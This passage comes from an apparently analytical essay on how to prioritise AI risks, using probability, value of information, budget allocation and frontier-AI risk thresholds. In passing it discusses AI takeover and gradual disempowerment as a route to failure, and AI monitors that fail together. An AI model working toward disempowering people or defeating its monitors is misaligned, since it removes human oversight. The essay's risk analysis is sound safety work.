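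The main example is the safety of particle colliders. One analysis used an argument with about 30 steps to put the risk that a collider in New York would turn the Earth into an exotic form of matter at less than 2 in a billion per year. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of an error, there would be a 0.3% chance that the argument was flawed, which is more than a million times the estimated risk. After the collider had been running for five years, two other researchers did find a gap in the argument. They repaired it, and the risk still looked tiny. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives a more extreme example, in which a physicist mentioned a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, though no argument is reliable enough to justify such confidence.

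The correction could raise or lower an estimate, but when the estimate is extremely low, almost any other figure would be higher. For moderate estimates, the correction is usually small. If there is a 20% chance that the argument behind A's 10% is flawed, and A's probability would be 5% in that case, the corrected figure is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 5% = 9%. If A's probability would be 20% instead, the corrected figure is 12%. Neither figure changes the order of A and B.

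*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) notes that the probabilities people claim for AI disaster are "very far from tiny", so most estimates of AI risk are not in the range where this correction dominates. The correction matters more for confident optimists. The forecaster who gave each of Cappelen and colleagues' four survival stories a 90% chance arrived at a 0.01% risk of destruction. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the whole approach is mistaken, perhaps because the stories fail together, and that the risk is then 10%. The overall risk becomes about 0.51%, which is still small but about fifty times higher, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the approach is mistaken.

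Ord and colleagues also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there were a 90% chance that their method was wrong and the report's estimate of one in a billion was right, the 10% chance that their method was right would raise the overall estimate to about one in ten million.

Additional arguments can reduce the problem if they are independent. The later safety case for the Large Hadron Collider combined three arguments: that black holes would evaporate, that stable ones would probably keep an electric charge, and that stable, neutral ones would already have destroyed old stars if they were dangerous. Each covers some of the cases where the previous one fails. Estimates of A and B, however, often share an assumption, such as that AI will keep improving quickly. Suppose there is a 20% chance that progress stalls and neither route is possible, and that otherwise A has a probability of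 12.5% and B 25%. The means are still 10% and 20%, and the covariance is 0.8 × 0.125 × 0.25 − 0.02 = 0.005, so the total is 27.5%. An error that scales both estimates by the same factor leaves B twice as probable as A.

### Repeated exposure to the same unknown risk

Variance matters when people face the same unknown level of risk more than once. If the risk is u both times, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is (1 − u)². The mean of this is (1 − a)² plus the variance of u, where a is the mean of u. For a given a, a wider spread therefore makes survival more likely.

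Suppose a developer releases ten AI systems, one after another, and relies on the same safety method for all of them. If we know that each release has a 10% risk of catastrophe, the cumulative risk is 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65.1%. Now suppose the method is either good, with a risk of 1% per release, or bad, with a risk of 19%, and that these are equally likely. The mean for any single release is still 10%, but the cumulative risk is:

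1 − (0.99¹⁰ + 0.81¹⁰)/2 = 1 − (0.904 + 0.122)/2 = 48.7%

The total is lower because the danger is concentrated in the futures with a bad method. Many of those futures would have had several catastrophes if the first had not ended the sequence, but the extra ones don't raise the chance of at least one. The total is lower only if the risk level stays the same from one release to the next. If the developer used a new method for every release, each independently having an even chance of being good or bad, the cumulative risk would be 65.1% again.

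Each release that goes well is evidence that the method is good, so the risk of the next one falls, from 10% at first to 9.1% after one success and 3.1% after ten. This evidence may be weaker if a catastrophe would kill everyone. Ord and colleagues describe an argument by Tegmark and Bostrom that the Earth's survival is not enough to show that we live in a safe universe, because observers in a dangerous one would also find that their planet had survived. If that is right, a clean record is weaker evidence against A than against B, since people could survive B and notice it. The argument doesn't affect the 48.7%, which is the risk as estimated before the first release.

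When a system fails only if two components both fail (an AND gate), uncertainty about a failure probability they share raises the expected risk. For example, two pumps of the same design might share an uncertain failure probability but otherwise fail independently. If that probability is known to be 10%, both pumps fail 1% of the time. If it is equally likely to be 1% or 19%, the average is still 10%, but the chance that both fail rises to 1.81%. Nuclear engineers call this effect a state-of-knowledge correlation, and Deng warns that calculating with mean values gives approximately the right mean only if the correlation is left out. Two copies of the same AI monitor would have this weakness too.

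Repeated exposure can reverse the order of two risks. The uncertain method, with its mean risk of 10% per release, is more dangerous over one to five releases than a danger with a known risk of 8% per release. From the sixth release on, the known danger has the higher cumulative risk, and after ten releases it reaches 56.6%, compared with 48.7% for the uncertain method. A and B may therefore rank differently over a century than over a year. To work out their ranking over a century from their yearly risks, we would also need to know how much of our uncertainty about each persists from one year to the next.

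## Choosing what to analyse without a ranking

A team can analyse a route to failure without knowing its rank, which was the fourth premise of the argument for analysing both routes. For example, it can trace how a takeover would unfold without knowing whether B is the larger risk. But a team with time for only one study this month has to choose between A and B before anyone has worked out how they rank over a century, and some choices are better than others.

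### What an analysis is worth

The value of information is how much better the expected result of a decision becomes if we learn something before deciding. To calculate it, we first find the expected result of the best choice given what we know now. Then, for each thing we might learn, we find the best choice and its expected result, and average these results, weighting each by how likely we are to learn that thing. The value of information is this average minus the first figure.

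In the earlier case, A's risk level is 10%, while B's has a 90% chance of being 1% and a 10% chance of being 91%, so both have a mean of 10%. Suppose A and B are independent and equally bad, and we have enough money to halve one of them.

| B's level | Chance of avoiding both if we halve A | Chance of avoiding both if we halve B |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% | 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5% |
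| 1% | 0.95 × 0.99 = 94.05% | 0.90 × 0.995 = 89.55% |
| 91% | 0.95 × 0.09 = 8.55% | 0.90 × 0.545 = 49.05% |

If we choose without knowing B's level, the chance of survival is 85.5% whichever route we halve. If we learn B's level first, we halve A when the level is 1% and B when it is 91%, which gives 0.9 × 94.05% + 0.1 × 49.05%, or about 89.6%. Learning B's level therefore raises the chance of survival by about 4 percentage points. Analysing A would add nothing, because we already know that its level is 10%. So analysing one risk can be more useful than analysing another even when the two are equal in expectation.

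Studies cost money and can be wrong. If a study of B gave the right answer only 80% of the time, survival would be 87.9%, and the study would be worth 2.4 points instead of 4. If the study were perfect but used part of the budget, it would still be worth doing as long as the remaining money could cut a route's risk by more than about 26%, compared with 50% for the full budget.

Information has no value if it can't change the decision. When we can halve either of two equally bad, independent risks, halving the larger one is always better, so learning B's level helps only if it could change which risk we think is larger. In the working pair, where B's mean is 20%, we would halve B if we knew nothing more. If B's level is either 5% or 35%, learning which is worth 1.25 points, because at 5% we would halve A instead. If it is either 15% or 25%, learning which is worth nothing, because we would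 halve B in both cases.

A study can also be valuable because it finds a better remedy. Suppose, in the equal-mean case, that a study of A had a 90% chance of finding a way to remove A completely with the resources needed to halve it. That study would also raise survival to 89.55%, so it could be worth as much as a study of B, even though we would learn nothing new about the size of either risk.

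### Ranking the analyses instead of the risks

Although the two risks have the same expected size, we concluded that B should be studied first. The fourth premise still holds, but we have ranked the analyses, which is awkward for anyone who hoped to avoid rankings. A team that studied A's level first would be wasting its time.

It can even be better to analyse the smaller risk first. Suppose disempowerment is half as bad as extinction, so x is 0.5, and the other figures stay the same. A's expected loss is 0.10 and B's is 0.05, so A is the larger risk. Without more information, we would halve A. If we learned that B's level was 91%, we would halve B instead, and being able to make that switch reduces the expected loss by about 0.018. Learning A's level still would not reduce it.

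We can rank the analyses even when we can't rank the risks. If we know only that x is between 0.2 and 1.5, B's expected loss is between 0.02 and 0.15, so it could be smaller or larger than A's 0.10. But learning B's level has positive value for every x in that range.

This calculation uses a probability for each level of B, an estimate of what the money can do, and at least a range for x. If several of these inputs are imprecise, the value of each study is also a range. When the ranges for two studies overlap, we may not be able to rank the studies, just as we could not rank the risks.

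### Which questions would change people's minds

In *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), the Forecasting Research Institute tried to measure how informative different questions about AI risk are. The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events). The interviewees estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that would change their estimates considerably. The researchers turned these events into 75 forecasting questions.

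Eight superforecasters gave quick answers to all 75 questions and more careful answers to a selection. For each question, they estimated how likely the event was and how likely extinction would be if it happened. The researchers used these estimates to calculate how far learning the question's answer would be expected to move a person's belief about extinction. They expressed the result as a percentage of the maximum, where 100% means the answer would settle whether extinction happens.

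Among questions due to be answered by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting websites. The highest-scoring question overall, at 6.34%, was whether AI would cause many deaths and the response would be ineffective. The next, at 3.55%, was whether AI systems would keep many people from using their money, voting or moving freely. The best of the popular questions scored 0.28%.

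The question about money, voting and movement describes something like an early stage of B, although the forecasters were estimating the probability of extinction. Both the superforecasters and a separate group of 11 experts ranked it first among the questions for 2030. So someone who cares only about extinction may still have a reason to watch for signs of B. But the evidence is weak, because the groups were small and much of the question's score came from one person with a strong opinion.

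The two groups disagreed about other questions. For the experts, whose average probability of extinction was 16.8%, the most informative question was whether the world would still lack an aligned AGI in 2070, which scored 14.71%. For the superforecasters, whose average was 0.25%, the same question scored 0.37% and ranked seventh out of 13. So the best question to study depends on what the person using the answer already believes.

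The measure that McCaslin and colleagues call "value of information" captures expected changes in belief, not improvements in decisions. By their measure, learning B's level in the equal-mean case would score about 75% even if nobody could do anything about A or B, which would make the information worthless for decisions. A question that barely changes anyone's beliefs can still be valuable if it changes a close decision about a large sum of money.

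### What a limited budget makes us compare

A funder who can pay for only one team has to compare something to decide which route to put first, but she doesn't have to compare the total size of A with the total size of B. This holds even if, as she may object, any good reasons for her choice amount to a ranking.

Ord's principle of proportionality in *The Precipice* does use total sizes. Under this principle, if a set of risks are equally tractable, or if we have no idea which is more tractable, the world should ideally divide its resources among them in proportion to how much each contributes to the total risk. An individual or group should then help bring the world's actual spending closer to that ideal. For the working pair, the ideal split is roughly a third for A and two thirds for B. If the world were spending the same amount on each, new money should go to B.

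Ord credits the idea to Owen Cotton-Barratt and doesn't derive it, but it follows from one simple assumption about diminishing returns. Suppose that every time spending on a route doubles, the route loses a tenth of its original probability, which is 1 point for A and 2 for B. If the world spends $10 million on A and $20 million on B, another million takes about 0.14 points off either, so there is no reason to move money between them. If it spends $15 million on each, another million removes about twice as much from B as from A. (These figures ignore the small overlap between the routes.)

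The rule fails if one route is known to be more tractable. If each doubling removed 30% of A's original probability but 10% of B's, the ideal split would be 60% for A and 40% for B, even though B is the larger risk. Ord estimates the probabilities of the main existential risks but does little to estimate how tractable they are, so anyone who applies his rule relies heavily on the assumption that they have no idea which risks are more tractable.

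A small donor can ignore the proportions and fund whichever option removes the most risk per dollar. If the world already spends $30 million on the two routes, a gift of $10,000 won't noticeably change the returns on either, so splitting it would move some of the money to the worse option. This is consistent with proportionality, which describes how all the world's money should be divided, because the donor decides only where the next small amount should go.

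With a larger budget, the best option changes as the money is spent. The table uses an invented example, which again ignores overlap, to show how many percentage points each additional team would take off the total risk.

| Additional team | On A | On B |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Second | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Third | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Fourth | 0.2 | 0.5 |

A funder with one team should put it on A. With four teams, she should put two on each route, which would lower the total by 5.1 points, compared with 3.7 if all four worked on A and 3.3 if all four worked on B. She should put a fifth team on B.

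We can choose how to divide the teams without knowing which risk is larger. As long as the table is right, the best division is the same whether A has a probability of 10% or 40%. Practice in other fields is similar. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes one use of risk management as setting priorities by ranking efforts to reduce risk, which is different from ranking the risks.

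The funder still needs an exchange rate if the harms differ in severity, but a rough one may be enough. If disempowerment is x times as bad as extinction, the first team on B is worth 1.2x and the first team on A is worth 2.0, so the first team should go to A unless x is above about 1.67. A funder who can say only that x is between 0.2 and 1.5 can't tell whether a 10% risk of extinction is worse than a 20% risk of disempowerment, but she knows to put her first team on A. She doesn't know where to put the second, because a second team on A is worth 1.0, and the first team on B is worth more than that only if x is above about 0.83. Her objection is partly right, because a limited budget makes her compare small changes and she can't settle all of those comparisons.

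### How people divide a budget

People find such decisions hard even when they have all the numbers. In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) asked participants to imagine running an organisation with $100 million to spend on three independent existential risks. For each risk, participants saw the probability of disaster and how far it would fall if they spent the whole budget on that risk. Spending half the budget would achieve half the reduction. The goal was to maximise the chance that none of the three disasters happened.

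The chance of surviving all three is the product of the separate chances, so a small improvement in one can help more than a large improvement in another. In one example, humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one risk and a 40% chance of surviving another. Raising the 4% to 9% gives an overall chance of 9% × 40% = 3.6%. Raising the 40% to 80% gives only 4% × 80% = 3.2%, although that improvement is eight times as large in percentage points.

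The best strategy depends on one ratio:

chance of surviving the risk now ÷ increase in that chance if the whole budget went to it

The next dollar should go to the risk with the lowest ratio, because spending it there increases the overall chance of survival by the largest factor. As spending on that risk grows, the chance of surviving it rises, and so does its ratio. If the ratio reaches that of the risk with the next-lowest ratio, further money should be split between the two.

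For the working pair, suppose that spending the whole budget on either route would lower its probability by 5 percentage points. The ratios are 0.90/0.05 = 18 for A and 0.80/0.05 = 16 for B, so B, with the lower ratio, comes first. If the budget could lower A's probability by 6 points instead, A's ratio would fall to 15 and A would come first. A one-point difference in tractability is enough to reverse the order, even though B is twice as probable as A.

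The researchers created 120 such problems with different numbers and gave each participant six. In the first experiment, 783 people in the United States completed the task and passed an attention check. They spread the money too evenly. Elga and colleagues measured evenness using entropy, which is 0 if all the money goes to one risk and about 1.10 if each risk gets a third. The average was 1.03 for the participants and 0.83 for the best allocations. People correctly gave more to risks that money was more effective at reducing, but didn't give enough to the risks humanity was least likely to survive.

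The participants' choices fitted a rule of thumb, in which they considered the chance of survival and the effect of spending separately instead of dividing one by the other, better than an attempt to maximise the sum of the three survival chances instead of the product. To maximise the sum, they should have spent everything on the risk that responded best to money, and they didn't.

A second experiment, with 1,289 other people, described the same problems in terms of avoiding disaster. Some participants also saw the factor by which the full budget would multiply the chance of avoiding each disaster, which gave them the information they needed to find the best strategy. Their allocations were no better, and 59% of this group failed the attention check, compared with about a third in the other groups. Elga and colleagues suggest showing decision-makers several complete budgets, each labelled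 with its estimated reduction in overall risk, so that they don't have to compare projects one by one.

The participants were members of the public, and policymakers might do better. The problems also assumed that every dollar achieves as much as the last, which the researchers acknowledge is unrealistic. With diminishing returns, spreading the money is often wiser, so people's habit of doing so may be less of a mistake in real life than in these problems.

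#### When the product matters

In a forum discussion of the study, Elga (2025) and a commenter, Vasco Grilo, debated how much the effect matters for real risks. Grilo pointed out that in one of the study's problems, the initial chance of surviving all three risks was only 0.08%. He thinks real extinction risks are very small. When they are, cutting one risk by a given amount raises the overall chance of survival by almost exactly that amount, regardless of the other risks. Someone can therefore add up the reductions and, ignoring diminishing returns, spend everything on the risk that each dollar reduces most.

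Elga agreed that the effect makes little difference when every risk is close to zero. Grilo replied that 10% was low enough. Elga then calculated that if the chances of surviving two risks are 90% and 99%, a small improvement in the first is worth 10% more than the same improvement in the second, because 0.99/0.90 = 1.10. If the first chance is 80%, the improvement is worth about 24% more. He accepted that the difference was modest for risks with a survival chance above 90%.

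Grilo's shortcut works well for optimists but badly for pessimists. In the working pair, reducing B by one percentage point is worth 12.5% more than reducing A by one point, since 0.90/0.80 = 1.125. A small error in estimating tractability could easily outweigh that difference. But for someone who gives misaligned AI a 90% chance of ending in ruin and misuse a 5% chance, a one-point reduction in the first risk is worth 9.5 times as much as the same reduction in the second.

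People may also misjudge small risks for other reasons. *People Missallocate Risk-Reduction Investments in Decisions Under Extinction Risk* describes a game of 100 rounds, with a 2.5%, 5% or 10% risk of "extinction" in each round. Players who went extinct lost their accumulated bonus and could earn no more. They could pay a small fixed sum, as often as they liked, to halve the remaining risk in the current round. The first payment removed 5 percentage points from a 10% risk but only 1.25 from a 2.5% risk. Players nevertheless spent too much on the small risks and too little on the large ones, and went extinct more often than they would have with the best strategy.

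### When the top of the list is a mistake

Suppose a funder estimates how much good each project would do and picks the one with the highest estimate. She should expect it to do less good than she estimated, even if her estimates are right on average, because choosing the highest estimate favours projects she has overestimated as well as projects that are good. James Smith and Robert Winkler (2006) named this problem the optimizer's curse.

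Suppose two routes to failure, A and B, each have a true risk of 10%. A forecaster's estimate for A is equally likely to be 9% or 11%, and her estimate for B is equally likely to be 5% or 15%, so both are right on average. When her estimate for B is 15%, B ranks first and is overestimated by 5 points. When it is 5%, A ranks first, and its estimate is still right on average. Her top estimate therefore averages 12.5%, which is 2.5 points too high, and all of that excess comes from B, whose estimate is noisier.

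With more routes, the effect becomes almost certain. If ten routes each have a true risk of 10%, and each estimate is independently 5% or 15% with equal chances, there is a 99.9% chance that the highest estimate is 15%. The funder would almost certainly see a large difference between the top and bottom of her list, even though all ten risks are the same size.

The usual remedy is to move each estimate towards what we would have expected before making it, and to move the noisier ones further. Suppose we expect, from experience with similar routes, that their true risks vary around 10% with a standard deviation of 3 points. The estimate for A is 12%, with a typical error of 1 point, and the estimate for B is 15%, with a typical error of 5 points. If the risks and the errors follow bell curves, the corrected estimates are about 11.8% for A and 11.3% for B, so A now has the slightly higher estimated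 risk.

This is consistent with the earlier finding that uncertainty about B's level is no reason to discount B. A mean that already takes account of everything we know, including how unreliable our methods are, needs no further correction. The curse applies to raw estimates, such as the output of a model or an expert's first guess. Nobody has a set of similar routes with known risks, so it is hard to say what raw estimates of AI risks should move towards, and two funders who agree on every raw estimate could still choose different corrections.

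The same problem affects lists of how much risk each project would remove. A funder who moves all her money to the project with the highest estimated return has probably picked one whose return she overestimated, so she has a reason to check the estimate before spending the money. The problem is a weaker objection to choosing which route to study, because studying a route with a noisy estimate can reveal the mistake.

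### Separate thresholds

AI companies can set a separate threshold for each risk, which lets them examine several risks without ranking them. Crossing a threshold triggers a response, such as more safety measures or a decision not to release a system. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes two kinds. A risk threshold limits how likely and how severe a harm may be, while a capability threshold describes something an AI system must not be able to do without extra safeguards.

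Other industries use risk thresholds. In US aviation, failures that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, the yearly risk of death to a member of the public from a plant is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Estimates of AI risk are much less reliable, so Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds.

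OpenAI's Preparedness Framework works with capability thresholds, in areas that OpenAI lists as biological, chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. In September 2026, OpenAI (2026) reported in the system card for GPT-6 Astra, a document describing the model's safety tests, that it was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI, a model reaches that level if it meets either of two conditions:

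- It can find previously unknown security flaws in many well-protected critical systems and develop working attacks on them, without human help.
- It can plan and carry out new kinds of cyberattack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

Neither condition mentions biological weapons, and nobody has to decide whether a cyberattack would be worse than an epidemic to apply them.

Anthropic also assesses its models area by area. In May 2026, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 covered chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, and high-stakes misalignment. In July, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 assessed the model partly by comparing it with an earlier model, Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had judged that Fable 5 posed very low alignment risk, and it found that Opus 5 was no more capable overall and showed no new worrying tendencies. Comparing two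 models on the same kind of risk doesn't require weighing different kinds of harm against each other.

Thresholds can replace a ranking because crossing any one of them is enough to stop a release. If a model crosses the thresholds for both biological and cyber risk, and the company won't release it until both problems are fixed, the company doesn't have to decide which problem is worse. This works only for someone who can refuse to go ahead. A government with a fixed budget can't postpone the risks its citizens face while it deals with each one, so it still has to set priorities.

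Someone also has to decide which risks get a threshold. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) notes that Anthropic's August 2026 report covered autonomy, automated AI research, and biological and chemical weapons, but left cyber risks out of its core threat models. He understands the argument that a cyberattack may not be catastrophic enough by itself, but finds the omission odd and thinks the company needs to address cyber risks in practice. To leave a risk out because it isn't severe enough, a company has to compare its severity with some standard, even if it never ranks the remaining risks.

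Route B is hard to fit into this system. Each threshold applies to what one model can do, but people could gradually lose control because thousands of organisations hand decisions to models that are individually harmless. A company could test every model it released, find that none crossed a threshold, and still contribute to Route B.

#### The total can still be too high

Separate thresholds have another weakness, which is that many acceptable risks can add up to an unacceptable one. Suppose a regulator accepts any route with a probability of catastrophe of 1% or less, and there are ten independent routes at exactly 1%. Every route passes, but the probability that at least one leads to catastrophe is:

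1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6%

That total is nearly as large as A in the working pair. If the routes were connected, the total could be anywhere from 1% to 10%. The regulator could also weaken the rules by accident. If she split one route into two versions and allowed 1% for each, she would double the risk she accepted from that route without changing the limit.

An obvious solution is to limit the total risk as well. Koessler and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act does this for high-risk AI systems by requiring both the remaining risk from each hazard and the overall remaining risk to be acceptable. But checking the overall risk requires estimates of probabilities that can be combined, and capability thresholds don't provide any. We can know that a model falls short of the Critical level in cybersecurity without knowing whether the remaining risk is 1% or 0.001%.

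A limit on the total risk also means the regulator has to compare routes again. To keep the total for ten independent routes below 1%, she could limit each to 0.1%. If one route's risk were much more expensive to reduce than the others', it would be cheaper to allow that route 0.5% and limit the other nine to 0.055% each, which also keeps the total just under 1%. To choose between these two sets of limits, she has to compare the cost of reducing each route's risk by another tenth of a percentage point. If the outcomes differ in severity, she also has to decide how much worse one is than another.
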